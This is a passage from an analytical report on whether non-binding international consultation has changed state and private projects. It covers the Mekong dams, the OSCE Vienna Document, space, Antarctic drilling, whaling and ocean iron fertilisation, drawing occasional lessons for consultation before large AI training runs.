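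3. The other members may ask for more information, a presentation or a visit to the site. The secretariat or a group of experts can review the design.
4. Each of the other members sends a written reply.
5. The Joint Committee, which consists of one senior official from each country, tries to agree on conditions for the project. If it fails, it records the objections.

The builder may not "implement" the project without giving the other states an opportunity to discuss and evaluate it. This amounts to a short standstill, but the procedures do not specify whether building access roads or workers' housing counts as implementation. The procedures are also weak against a state that sends no documents, since the Joint Committee can only request them.

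The Commission cannot veto a dam. Its Joint Committee decides unanimously, and only the committee can extend the six-month consultation period. Laos, which is building the dam, is a member, so it can block an extension or any joint opinion it dislikes. If the committee fails to agree, the dispute goes to a council of ministers, which also decides unanimously, and then to the four governments, which can call in a mediator only if they all agree.

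The treaty does contain one duty to stop. A state that receives valid evidence that it is causing substantial damage to another must immediately stop the alleged cause until the parties have established responsibility. But the duty applies only after the harm has begun, and proving the harm requires good records of the river from before the dam.

The division by season also has problems. An Pich Hatda, then the Commission's chief executive, points out in *From Transparent to Transparency* that the river carries most of its sediment in the wet season and that dams block fish in both seasons. Dams on tributaries also trap sediment, yet they need only notification. The negotiators had been thinking about how much water would reach the delta, but the dams that followed mainly threatened fish and sediment.

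### Xayaburi

The Xayaburi dam in northern Laos was the first project to go through prior consultation. It has a capacity of 1,285 megawatts and cost about $3.8 billion. A subsidiary of the Thai construction company CH. Karnchang developed it, and about 95% of the electricity goes to Thailand. The consultation and the project advanced side by side:

| Date | Consultation | Project |
|---|---|---|
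| November 2008 | | Laos and the developer sign a development agreement |
| September 2010 | Laos submits its documents | |
| October 2010 | The six months begin | Laos signs the concession agreement |
| Late 2010 | | Preparatory work begins |
| March 2011 | The secretariat completes its technical review | |
| April 2011 | The Joint Committee fails to agree | |
| October 2011 | | The developer signs the power purchase agreement |
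| December 2011 | The members agree to study the effects of mainstream dams | |
| March 2012 | | Construction of the dam begins |
| November 2012 | | Laos holds the official ground-breaking ceremony |
| January 2019 | The Commission publishes its review of the redesign | |
| October 2019 | | The dam begins commercial operation |

The Mekong River Commission's technical review, the *Prior Consultation Project Review Report* (2011), is dated 24 March 2011, only 29 days before the six-month consultation ended. The fisheries experts concluded that the planned fish ladder would be ineffective. They proposed a longer, more natural bypass channel carrying more water, a separate fish lift, and changes that would let fish swim upstream through the ships' lock. Even so, they expected the river to lose species over time, because the water in the reservoir would move too slowly to carry larvae downstream.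 They saw a strong possibility that the migrating Mekong giant catfish would become extinct.

The sediment experts found that the reservoir would lose about 60% of its capacity in 30 years, but only 30% if the operator regularly flushed sediment through the dam. Flushing would reduce electricity output in the short term but protect it in the long term. The reviewers were less worried about water. They found that Xayaburi would not materially change the quantity or timing of the flow to the Tonle Sap or the delta.

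Much of their concern was about the dams that would follow Xayaburi, which was one of six planned upstream of the Lao capital, Vientiane. The Mekong River Commission estimated that the six together would cut the fish catch by about 66,000 tonnes a year and put the livelihoods of about 450,000 people at some risk. In October 2010, a separate assessment that the Commission had ordered recommended that all four countries postpone dams on the river's main channel for ten years.

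Vietnam asked for that in April 2011, and Cambodia asked for more studies of the effects across borders. Kirk Herbertson of the campaign group International Rivers writes in *Xayaburi Dam* (2013) that their complaint had a factual basis, because the environmental assessment Laos had supplied covered effects only as far as ten kilometres downstream. He also accuses Laos and CH. Karnchang of starting work in late 2010, before the four governments had met to discuss the dam. Laos replied that the procedure allowed "preparatory work".

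The parties also disagreed about when the consultation had ended. Laos considered it over after six months. Herbertson argues that international law entitled the other countries to an extension and that Laos had never tried in good faith to reach agreement. His reading resembles the Lake Lanoux tribunal's requirement that a state take its neighbour's proposals seriously. But no court or arbitrator ruled on Xayaburi, and the Mekong treaty does not give any member the right to take a dispute to one.

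Laos hired the Finnish engineering firm Pöyry to compare the dam's design with the Commission's recommendations. In August 2011 Pöyry recommended more fish passages, better handling of sediment and further studies, but did not think Laos had to wait for the studies before building. Pöyry later received the contract to modify the design and supervise construction, so it had a financial interest in its findings. The Commission published critical observations on Pöyry's report that November (listed in Alistair Rieu-Clarke, *Notification and Consultation Procedures Under the Mekong Agreement*, 2014).

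Construction of the dam began in March 2012. Cambodia threatened in April to take Laos to an international court, and in May Laos announced that it had halted the work. In July the press reported that construction was continuing. Laos held its ground-breaking ceremony on 7 November, about a year and a half after the consultation period ended. A Lao official presented the delay as a concession, telling the *Vientiane Times* that Laos could have started at once but had waited because its neighbours were worried. Since work had begun long before the ceremony, the true delay was probably much shorter.

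### What the redesign changed

The redesign was more substantial than the delay. *Expert Commentary on the ‘Review of Design Changes Made for the Xayaburi’* (Hirsch and Hensengerth, 2019) reports that the developer rebuilt the fish ladder to lead to two fish locks that lift fish over the dam. It also provided for a fish lift in case the locks prove inadequate, and for fish to use the ships' lock as a second route. It reduced the number of turbine blades from six to five so that they would strike fewer fish, and added low gates to flush out sediment.

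Estimates of the redesign's cost vary. Laos spoke of an additional $100 million in 2012, according to Herbertson, while Hirsch and Hensengerth give a reported figure of $400 million. In 2016 CH. Karnchang also received a contract worth 19 billion baht, then about $540 million, for environmental work at the dam, although some of that work may have been unrelated to the consultation. The $400 million figure is the best one for the redesign because it is later than the Lao figure and refers to a specific list of changes. It is about a tenth of the dam's cost, but it also covers navigation facilities and earthquake studies, so the amount spent on protecting fish and sediment was smaller.

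It is much less clear whether the changes work. In its 2019 review, the Commission credited the developer with significant efforts and investments but found too little information to judge their likely effect. Hirsch and Hensengerth, whom International Rivers commissioned to comment on the review, note that most of the developer's reports were summary PowerPoint presentations. The Commission's reviewers did not receive the rules for operating the dam. They also found no sign of the entrances near the riverbed that the 2011 review had recommended, and noted that nobody had tested such fish passages anywhere.

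One detail gives an idea of how far the developer was willing to go. The fish pass needed an average of 83 cubic metres of water per second, and the developer objected that this would reduce profits, since the same water could have generated electricity. The power in question is roughly:

density of water × gravity × flow × height of fall × efficiency = 1,000 × 9.81 × 83 × 18 × 0.9 ≈ 13 million watts

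That is 13 megawatts, or about 1% of the dam's capacity. The developer changed the design to use a lower flow, with a small auxiliary turbine. It had accepted large one-off construction costs but resisted even a small permanent loss of income.

### Don Sahong, the later dams and the Funan Techo canal

Laos tried to avoid consultation on its second dam, Don Sahong, less than two kilometres from the Cambodian border. In September 2013 it only notified the Commission, arguing that the dam would block one channel and not the whole mainstream. Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam insisted on prior consultation, and in June 2014 Laos gave in. The members again failed to agree and referred the matter to their governments in June 2015. Laos signed the concession three months later, and the dam was fully operational by January 2020.

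The pressure changed the procedure Laos followed but did not prevent the dam. Cambodia, which had objected out of concern for its fisheries, began buying the dam's electricity in 2020. The last Irrawaddy dolphin in the Lao part of the river died in 2022. Conservationists had predicted that the dam would wipe out this small population, though fishing also threatened it.

After these two failures to agree, the Commission stopped asking its members to approve or reject dams. For Pak Beng, which went through consultation in 2016 and 2017, it introduced a joint statement that invites Laos to "make every effort" to carry out measures against harm. Later consultations added an action plan and monitoring, which continue through final design, construction and operation. An regards this as progress because the members now discuss how to build a better dam. He writes that Laos could see the earlier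 call for a ten-year moratorium as a de facto veto.

The consultation on Pak Lay followed in 2018 and the one on Luang Prabang in 2019, and both ended within a year. The Thai state electricity utility, EGAT, signed contracts to buy power from Luang Prabang in 2022 and from Pak Lay and Pak Beng in 2023. In 2025 Luang Prabang was well into construction, with operation planned for 2030, and the developers of Pak Lay and Pak Beng were aiming for 2032 and 2033. None of the three dams is operating yet, so it is too early to know whether the joint statements have reduced harm.

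The consultation on the Sanakham dam went differently. It began in July 2020 and was still open in 2024, by which time it had lasted eight times as long as the procedure allows. The site is close to the Thai border, and Thai officials dismissed the technical documents as inadequate and suggested that Thailand might not buy the power.

Cambodia has since used the argument it rejected at Don Sahong. In August 2023 it notified the Commission of the Funan Techo canal, which will link the Mekong system to the Gulf of Thailand. It classified the canal as a tributary project, so that notification would be enough. Vietnam asked for more information about the effects on the delta, and some outside analysts argued that the canal's connection to the mainstream required prior consultation. Cambodia broke ground in August 2024 and signed a financing agreement worth about $1.2 billion with China in April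 2025.

On the outcome scale, the results look like this:

| Project | Result | How much the consultation probably contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Xayaburi | Modified, with a short delay | A great deal to the redesign, less to the delay |
| Don Sahong | Disclosed, possibly delayed | It forced Laos to supply more information; its effect on the design is unclear |
| Pak Beng, Pak Lay, Luang Prabang | Disclosed, with promises of modification | Unknown until the dams operate |
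| Sanakham | Delayed | Some, but Thailand's position as the likely buyer may matter more |
| Funan Techo canal | Only disclosed | Cambodia notified the others but held no prior consultation |

None of these projects counts as stopped, but the table leaves out projects that governments dropped before submitting them. Cambodia announced in 2020 that it would build no dams on the mainstream for ten years, which shelved two large projects, Sambor and Stung Treng. It decided this as part of its own energy planning, and neither dam had reached the consultation stage.

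### Better designs or cover for decisions already taken?

An claims that the consultation prompted the redesign of Xayaburi, and the evidence for this is good. The redesign came after the technical review, and several of its features match the reviewers' requests: the provision for a fish lift, the use of the ships' lock by fish, and the low sediment gates. Pöyry also worked directly from the Commission's recommendations. A developer acting alone would probably not have chosen the same features.

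Laos and the developer did not necessarily make these changes for their neighbours' sake. The sediment gates protect the reservoir, and therefore the developer's income, so the advice about them corrected a mistake that would have hurt the developer itself. The fish passages are better evidence of outside influence because they cost money and earn nothing, but they are also the part of the redesign whose success is most doubtful.

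Critics reply that the consultation served mainly to legitimise a decision that Laos had already taken, and the dates support them. Laos signed the concession agreement in the month that the consultation began. In March 2011 the Mekong River Commission called for discussion on including its recommendations in the concession and power purchase agreements, but Laos had signed the concession agreement five months earlier. Both contracts helped to determine how the operator could run the dam, and because both remained secret, the 2019 reviewers could not find out whether the operator would be able to adjust the flow for the fish.

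The procedure also gave Laos a defence. Laos maintained throughout that it had complied with the treaty because it had consulted its neighbours and considered their comments. A government that breaks no rule has less to fear for its reputation, a weakness that theory predicts for advice without legal force. Under its newer approach, the Commission no longer asks whether a dam should be built. This approach may well lead to better dams, but it cannot bring about the ten-year pause that the Commission's own assessment had recommended.

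On the evidence so far, the consultation changed the dam's design, as the Commission claims, but came too late to affect the decision to build it, as critics argue. In its 2019 review, the Commission recommended that future developers consider protective measures earlier, while they are still working out whether a project will be profitable. An AI developer that consults other countries only after it has bought the chips and promised investors a model would be in much the same position as Laos in October 2010.

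### Who had leverage over Laos

Cambodia and Vietnam stood to lose most from the Xayaburi dam, but Laos needed Thailand's money, not theirs, to build it. Six Thai banks lent 80 billion baht (about $2.7 billion) for the dam, and the Thai state owned two of them, Krung Thai Bank and the Export-Import Bank of Thailand. EGAT, Thailand's state electricity utility, agreed to buy nearly all the electricity.

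Thailand could therefore have stopped or delayed the dam without a veto. If EGAT had refused to sign until the four members agreed, the developer would have had no buyer for most of the dam's electricity. Instead, EGAT signed the contract in October 2011, two months before the members agreed on further study. That study came out in 2018, when the dam was nearly complete. According to Herbertson, Thailand was silent during much of the dispute while it quietly financed the project.

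Sanakham also supports the interpretation that a builder concedes more when the objections come from someone whose business it needs. The dam's likely buyer was among the critics, and the consultation has lasted for years. This one case is not proof, since Laos may also have had trouble financing the dam or been less interested in building it. For a training run, chip suppliers, cloud companies and large customers might have similar leverage, but most of them would have no seat in a forum of governments.

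Diplomatic pressure from downstream had some effect of its own. Laos announced the halt at Xayaburi within weeks of Cambodia's threat to go to court, and it accepted consultation on Don Sahong after all three neighbours insisted. In both cases the neighbours won a concession on timing or procedure, but Laos still built the dam. The neighbours' resolve also weakened as their interests changed. Cambodia now buys power from Don Sahong, and a Vietnamese state-owned company invested in the Luang Prabang dam.

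China's dams on the upper river suggest what happens when a country has no duty to consult. In its review of Xayaburi, the Mekong River Commission estimated that the large Chinese storage dams reduce the river's sediment by up to 45%, and that Xayaburi's own effect is small in comparison. China did not have to submit those dams to the Commission, wait six months or answer its neighbours' experts. It has shared some data on water levels since 2002 but has said little about how it operates the dams. The Commission got far more information and a costly redesign from Laos, a poorer country that depended on its neighbours for money and customers. It has had no comparable success with China, the most powerful state on the river.

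## Four other cases in which states had to consult but could not be stopped

The next four cases involve Russia, China and Japan, which did not depend on the objecting governments the way Laos depended on Thailand. The acts were a troop build-up, a missile test in space, drilling into a lake under the Antarctic ice, and whaling. Each time, the state had accepted a duty to explain or discuss such plans, and no other state had a veto.

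### Troop movements and the Vienna Document

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The Vienna Document, their set of rules on military openness, binds them politically but not legally. It requires states to give advance notice of exercises and deployments above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

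A separate procedure covers "unusual and unscheduled" military activity. Under the text published by the OSCE, it has three steps:

1. A worried state asks for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours.
2. If the reply does not satisfy it, the worried state may ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.
3. Either state may then call a meeting of all participating states, which can recommend ways of halting the activity.

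Raynova (2016) notes in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that the procedure applies only once the activity has begun. States therefore cannot use it to consult before a troop movement, although they can still use it before an attack.

The OSCE (2011) lists seven uses of the procedure between 1991 and 2008. The closest to a success was in August 1991, when Hungary asked Yugoslavia about flights over Hungarian territory and troops at the border. The two sides met the next day and agreed on a joint report. In 1999 Belarus questioned seven states about NATO's military operation against Yugoslavia. Six replied, but the bombing continued. Georgia and Russia questioned each other in May 2008 and were at war by August. Schmidt, in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, judges that most of the seven requests left the requesting states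 dissatisfied.

Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border. Russia reportedly stayed away from the joint meeting, but it let Swiss inspectors visit two regions in May and pulled back some of its forces. By November it was building up again. The events of early 2022 followed quickly:

| Date | Request or meeting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Latvia asks to inspect parts of two Russian regions | Russia declines, reportedly because of Covid-19 |
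| 26 January | Russia briefs the OSCE voluntarily on its joint exercise with Belarus | It puts the exercise below the size that requires notice |
| 9 February | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania question Belarus about the exercise | Belarus gives the same answer |
| 11 February | Ukraine questions Russia | Russia misses the 48-hour deadline |
| 15 February | Ukraine's meeting with Russia, open to other concerned states | Russia stays away |
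| 16 February | All participating states discuss Belarus | Belarus attends and Russia does not |
| 18 February | All participating states discuss Russia | Russia stays away |
| 24 February | | Russian forces attack Ukraine |

Russia replied on 14 February. According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Russia denied conducting any significant military activity that would require notice and concluded that the procedure did not apply. Ukraine rejected the reply as late and empty. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) records that on 18 February the Ukrainian delegation estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea. The lower figure is 14 times the threshold for notice.

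Belarus, by contrast, attended the meetings, invited Latvia and Lithuania to observe the last days of the exercise, and agreed on mutual observation visits with Ukraine. The Delegation of Belarus (2022) presented its attendance as proof that it honoured "the letter and spirit" of the Vienna Document. But Belarus would not tell the Baltic states how many troops were taking part or when the Russian troops would leave. Some of the forces that attacked Ukraine on 24 February came from Belarus. A state can cooperate just enough to make a dangerous plan look harmless, so a consultation body should give little credit for attendance alone.

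Consultation under the Vienna Document did not affect Russia's attack on Ukraine. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, concludes that the document helped draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. *Russia must cease threats and attacks against civilians and civilian infrastructure* (2026), a statement to the OSCE by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, conceded that such measures cannot stop a determined state, but called the refusal to engage seriously "an important early warning signal". The signal was probably weak, because Russia had also skipped the meeting in April 2021 and did not invade that spring.

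States can also get around the thresholds for notice. Schmidt describes how many countries put the units in one exercise under different commands so that each part stays below the limit. NATO members accused Russia of splitting up large exercises for the same reason. Developers could do something similar with a compute threshold if the rules let them count one long training run as several short ones.

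In December 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks ruled out an independent role for the OSCE in any future system of conventional arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

### Space and a duty that nobody has used

Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must hold "appropriate international consultations" before proceeding with any activity that it has "reason to believe" could cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful use of space. Another state that fears such interference may request consultation.

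The treaty provides no forum or deadline for these talks. During the negotiations, Japan proposed that states report to the UN secretary-general, but the Soviet Union objected that direct contact would be faster.

Listner's *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* traces the duty to consult back to Project West Ford, a 1961 US Air Force plan to release a belt of tiny copper needles around the Earth to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared that the belt would spoil their observations, and the Kennedy administration promised to evaluate the first release before making another. The first batch, launched that October, failed to spread out properly. An international committee of scientists then demanded consultation before the next launch, and the Soviet Union pressed the United States at the UN. The United States agreed to wait until it had analysed the first attempt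 and could share the results. It launched again in May 1963, and the needles did no harm to astronomy.

West Ford counts as delayed, and perhaps also as modified, because the administration had promised to adopt any safeguards the evaluation called for. The United States made these concessions before it had any treaty duty to consult, and the duty that later resulted from the affair has achieved less.

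On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites, about 850 kilometres up, with a missile. The impact created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and about 2,850 were still in orbit in February 2022. Any of them could wreck another satellite, so the test plainly had the potential for harmful interference. TRENDS's *Ambiguity in Orbit* states that the United States, Britain and Japan were among the countries that protested, and that China gave no advance warning. China claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others. Even if that is true, a warning is only notification, and Listner notes that China did not formally invoke the duty to consult. Japan asked China to confirm the test only after it had taken place.

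Listner found in late 2022 that no state had ever formally invoked either the duty to consult or the right to request consultation. The United States announced well in advance that it would shoot down a failing satellite of its own in 2008, but no state asked to consult. India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 also destroyed satellites without consulting. Governments have instead complained afterwards through other channels. In December 2021 China protested to the UN secretary-general about two alleged near-collisions between its space station and Starlink satellites, but cited a different article of the treaty. Defense News' *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026) reports that the United States denounced Russia at the UN in October 2026 for steering a military satellite to within a third of a mile of a commercial one.

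Secrecy explains much of this. Listner thinks Western intelligence agencies probably knew that China was preparing its test, but requesting consultation could have exposed their sources. A state that demands consultation about a rival's military project also invites the same demand about its own. Listner also argues that decades of silence may have created an unwritten legal exception for national security. His evidence is thin, because no government has openly claimed such an exception and the clearest statement he quotes comes from a retired Russian general. But in practice, states behave as if the exception existed. A government that declared a training run a national security matter could easily act as if it were exempt from a similar duty to consult.

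The requirement to consult didn't affect China's test, but China held no consultations, so the case can't show whether they would have failed. Consultation might have persuaded China to choose a lower target without giving up the demonstration it wanted. India's 2019 test took place at only about 280 kilometres, where the thin upper atmosphere brings debris down much sooner.

### Antarctica and Lake Vostok

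The Antarctic procedure gives reviewers far more time. Under the 1991 Madrid Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which covers environmental protection, a government planning an activity with more than a "minor or transitory" impact must write a comprehensive environmental evaluation and circulate a draft to the other parties, which have 90 days to comment. The Committee for Environmental Protection, made up of government representatives, then advises the annual treaty meeting.

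The government may not make its final decision until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft. This creates a standstill period, which nobody can extend beyond 15 months. The final evaluation must respond to the comments, and the government must circulate it at least 60 days before work begins. The government proposing the project then decides alone whether to proceed.

Lake Vostok lies under almost four kilometres of ice near a Russian research station. The ice has cut it off from the surface for millions of years, and biologists wanted to know whether anything lived there. In 1998, Russian drillers stopped about 130 metres above the water because of fears of contamination. Their borehole contained tens of tonnes of kerosene and freon, which kept it from closing under the pressure of the ice.

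Russia later proposed to sample the lake, and the Committee for Environmental Protection discussed its draft evaluation in 2003. Other countries worried that the drilling fluid, or microbes in it, would enter the lake. Russia planned to keep the pressure in the borehole below that of the lake, so that when the drill broke through, water would rise into the hole, push the fluid upwards and freeze. The drillers could return the next season to collect the ice.

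Russia completed its final evaluation in 2010, kept to this basic method and reached the lake on 5 February 2012. Water rushed up the borehole as planned but mixed with the drilling fluid. When Russian scientists reported traces of an unknown bacterium in 2013, others could not easily tell whether it had come from the lake or the borehole.

The project was disclosed in detail and delayed by years, but it isn't clear that the review caused much of the delay. Drilling at that depth was slow, and in 2007 the team lost a drill and had to bore around it. The 1998 halt is better evidence that outside concern mattered. The drillers gave up little by stopping then, because they had already recovered a very long ice core, and many of the people involved were scientists who wanted an uncontaminated lake as much as their critics did.

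A famous case like Vostok may be unusual, so Alan Hemmings and Lorne Kriwoken looked at the practice as a whole in *High Level Antarctic EIA Under the Madrid Protocol* (2010), comparing draft evaluations, the comments on them and what governments then did. They found no project that a government had abandoned or substantially changed because of the international review. Governments added information and clarified their evaluations, but built stations and drilled holes much as planned.

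This result is worse than Xayaburi's, where the review at least led to a redesign. Timing is a likely reason for both results. By the time a government circulates a draft evaluation for a research station, it has usually chosen the site and secured the funding. Antarctic projects also have no customer with as much leverage as the Thai electricity utility.

### Japanese whaling and the court

The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling from 1986, but its 1946 founding treaty lets a member issue special permits to kill whales for scientific research. The member sets the number of whales and the conditions. Before issuing the permits, it must send them to the Commission's Scientific Committee, which can review and comment on them but cannot refuse them.

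In 1987, Japan's first research plan for the Antarctic proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. After strong criticism, Japan dropped the sperm whales and reduced the number of minke whales to about 300. The Committee may deserve only part of the credit for this large change, because the United States could restrict Japanese fishing in its waters in response to whaling, which gave Japan a commercial reason to compromise.

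Review had less effect on the second programme, JARPA II. In 2005 Japan proposed to kill about 850 minke whales a year and, in later seasons, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Sixty-three members of the Scientific Committee refused to take part in the review, arguing that nobody could judge the new plan before the Committee had assessed the results of the old one. The Commission passed a resolution strongly urging Japan to withdraw the programme or use non-lethal methods, but Japan began the hunt that winter.

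Japan made one notable concession. In December 2007, at the request of the Commission's American chairman, it suspended its plan to kill humpbacks for as long as talks on the Commission's future made progress. It never killed any humpbacks under JARPA II. The concession came from diplomacy within the Commission, not from the scientific review, and Japan gave up only a part of the programme that it had not yet started.

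In 2010, Australia challenged Japan's JARPA II whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke them. The court considered whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to its stated aims, not whether killing whales can ever be good science. It found that Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill.

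The Commission's resolutions were non-binding, but the court held that Japan's duty to cooperate with the Commission required it to give "due regard" to recommendations about non-lethal methods. The court then faulted Japan for showing little sign that it had studied such methods when it planned JARPA II. The duty to give due regard resembles the duty to consult in good faith in the Lake Lanoux case. Australia could bring the case against Japan because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

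| | What it achieved | What it did not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Review and diplomacy in the Commission | Published plans; a smaller first programme; no killing of humpbacks | An end to either programme |
| The court | An end to JARPA II; one winter with no Antarctic whaling | An end to research whaling |

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the winter of 2014–15. It then proposed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel concluded that Japan had not demonstrated the need for lethal sampling, and the Scientific Committee was divided. Japan went ahead in December 2015 and killed 333 whales. The target was about 60% lower than under JARPA II, but the catch was higher than in either of the last two seasons before the judgment. Japan had caught only 103 and then 251 whales in those seasons, partly because activists disrupted the hunt.

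In October 2015 Japan also protected itself against a similar case by excluding disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 2018 the Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced that December that it would leave the Commission, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

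Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic when it left the whaling treaty. Critics had wanted an end to those hunts for three decades, but it is difficult to count this as a success for consultation, because the distant hunts had been expensive and Japan could no longer use the treaty's research exemption. Japan also no longer had to submit its plans to the Scientific Committee before a hunt. When members can leave, pressure from a consultation body or a court can lead them to do so, and the body then loses the access it needs to review their plans.

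### Comparing the four

| Act | Stakes for the state | Visibility beforehand | Reversibility | Time from notice to act | Result of consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian attack on Ukraine | Very high | Troops visible, intention disputed | Troops could withdraw, but a war cannot be undone | 13 days from Ukraine's request | Unaffected |
| Chinese satellite test | High, military | Known at most to a few governments | Debris lasts for decades | No formal notice | Unaffected; China held no consultation |
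| Drilling into Lake Vostok | Moderate: science and prestige | Published plans | Contamination may be permanent | About nine years from discussion of the draft | Disclosed, with a delay of uncertain cause |
| JARPA II whaling | Moderate: some jobs, strong feelings at home | Published plans and catches | Dead whales are lost, but quotas can change each year | Less than a year | Disclosed, with one modification |

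Of the differences among the four cases, the size of the stakes best fits the results. Russia and China conceded nothing on matters of military power, while Russia in Antarctica and Japan at sea disclosed their plans and sometimes made changes that were easy to make. The reputational model predicts this pattern, but these four cases can't establish it, partly because the two acts with the highest stakes were also the two military ones and the two with the least time for discussion.

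Time and visibility were not enough by themselves to stop a state. Reviewers had years to discuss Lake Vostok, and Russia still drilled into it. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian army around Ukraine for months before it invaded. The images helped other governments prepare, which was valuable but did not prevent the invasion.

The risk of irreversible harm seems to have persuaded people to wait in only two episodes, the pause in West Ford and the halt above Lake Vostok in 1998, though it ought to be a state's strongest reason to wait. Both projects had a natural place to pause after a first stage, and no one had to abandon the goal to wait. A developer could similarly pause a training run at certain points to test the model, although a rival may use the time to catch up.

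A consultation body has more chances to influence an activity that is repeated. Because Japan hunted whales every year, it could drop one species and keep the programme, and critics could return with better evidence. Developers also train one model after another, so advice that comes too late for one run could still affect the next.

### The plans that nobody hears about

The evidence from all four cases is biased in the same way as the history of the Mekong dams. When a state refuses to change its plans, the refusal makes news and is documented in protests, resolutions and court judgments. But if a ministry drops a plan because it expects the neighbours to object, there may be no document outside the ministry.

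Suppose that governments consider 100 projects. They quietly abandon 15 because they expect a hostile review, and submit the other 85. The review stops or substantially changes 5 of those. Anyone who studies only the submitted projects will find an effect in 5 out of 85, or 6%, when the true figure is 20 out of 100. A historian who studies only the famous disputes may find no effect. Hemmings and Kriwoken avoid the historian's error by covering ordinary evaluations as well as famous ones, but they cannot count the projects that governments abandoned before review.

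Australia is a possible example. In 2018 it announced plans for a 2,700-metre paved runway in East Antarctica, which would have needed a comprehensive evaluation. Scientists and environmental groups objected, and in November 2021 the government cancelled the runway before the other treaty states had formally reviewed a draft. It cited environmental effects, rising costs and a construction period of about 20 years. The prospect of an international review may have contributed, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

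The evidence on the Vienna Document has a different gap, because people rarely write about cases in which a neighbour's truthful explanation settled the worry and no war followed. Schmidt notes that inspections in 2014 indicated that major Russian exercises outside the area of the Ukraine conflict were not directed against other countries. Such reassurance could have prevented an overreaction, but a history of famous failures would probably leave it out.

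The bias can also make consultation look more effective than it was. A government that expects to make a concession may ask for more than it needs, then present the reduction as a response to advice. There is no proof that Japan did this in 1987, but its cut from 825 whales to 300 shows a large effect only if it seriously intended to kill 825.

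## Scientists and private firms facing non-binding international advice

Companies carry out most frontier training runs. Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government and can run out of money. In four cases, private firms or university scientists faced outside advice that nobody could enforce directly. A Canadian company and a Chinese biophysicist went ahead, while a group of flu researchers and a Harvard team held back.

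### Iron in the Pacific

Adding iron to parts of the open ocean that have too little makes plankton bloom, and when the plankton die and sink they carry some carbon to the deep sea. Several companies hoped to sell credits for that carbon, but scientists warned that the blooms could be toxic. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, resolved that ocean fertilisation should not be allowed except for legitimate scientific research. The treaties' Intersessional Technical Working Group on Ocean Fertilization described the resolution as non-binding. In 2010 the parties added a framework for judging research proposals, with provisions on notification and consultation.

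The American businessman Russ George had already tried to enter the ocean fertilization business with a company named Planktos. According to ETC Group (2013), which campaigned against such projects, Planktos suspended operations when it ran out of funds and blamed a "disinformation campaign" by its opponents. George later found money in Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii off western Canada. The Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization* recounts that its members voted to put $2.5 million into the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. They wanted more salmon and, in time, income from carbon credits. In July 2012 the company's crew poured about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into international waters some 200 nautical miles west of the islands.

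The public heard about the project only afterwards, but the Canadian government knew earlier. In NEWS1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012), a spokesman for the environment minister said officials had told the company that releasing iron would break Canadian law, even outside the 200-mile limit, unless it was legitimate research. According to Common Dreams (2012), citing the *Guardian*, officials met the company in June, voiced misgivings and apparently did nothing more. The minister, Peter Kent, told parliament in October that nobody had asked his department to approve the release. His spokesman told APTN that Kent had learned of the project three days earlier, although his department had opened an investigation in August.

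The company maintained that the release was lawful research. The treaty parties' resolution exempted research, but Canada had never received an application that would have let it judge whether the project qualified. An AI developer could use a similar exemption in the same way, by describing a large training run as a safety experiment.

In November 2012 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol expressed "grave concern" (*International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing*, 2012) and left enforcement to Canada. Canadian officers obtained search warrants for the company's offices and ship. The company asked a court to set the warrants aside but lost, and it could face up to ten charges, according to The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*. The investigation was still open in April 2016, and the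 Haida Gwaii Observer later reported that it had not led to charges.

International advice did not affect the 2012 release, but the company never carried out the further releases it had planned. Its directors removed George, and the company became inactive. The investigation and the international outcry probably contributed, though the directors also accused George of inflating his qualifications. Jason McNamee, another organiser, went on to a venture that wanted to release up to 10 tonnes of iron off Chile. Scientific American's *Iron-Dumping Ocean Experiment Sparks Controversy* reported in 2017 that this time the promoters sought government permits first and promised to follow the international protocols voluntarily.

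In 2013 the treaty parties agreed on a binding version of their rules, but it has still not entered into force. Only nine states have ratified it, according to the *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the body that protects the north-east Atlantic. Canada has not ratified it. More than fifty start-ups now want to use the sea to remove carbon. In October 2026 the parties adopted frameworks for assessing research into three methods, including ocean fertilisation. Governments are to apply these frameworks case by case (PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026)).

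Canada has nevertheless made the non-binding advice compulsory for its own citizens. According to the Government of Canada's *Disposal at sea*, Canadians, Canadian ships and anyone loading material in Canada may fertilise the high seas only if officials accept the project as legitimate research. A project that yields direct financial gain cannot qualify. A home government could likewise make the opinions of an AI consultation body compulsory without waiting for a treaty.

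### The gene-edited babies

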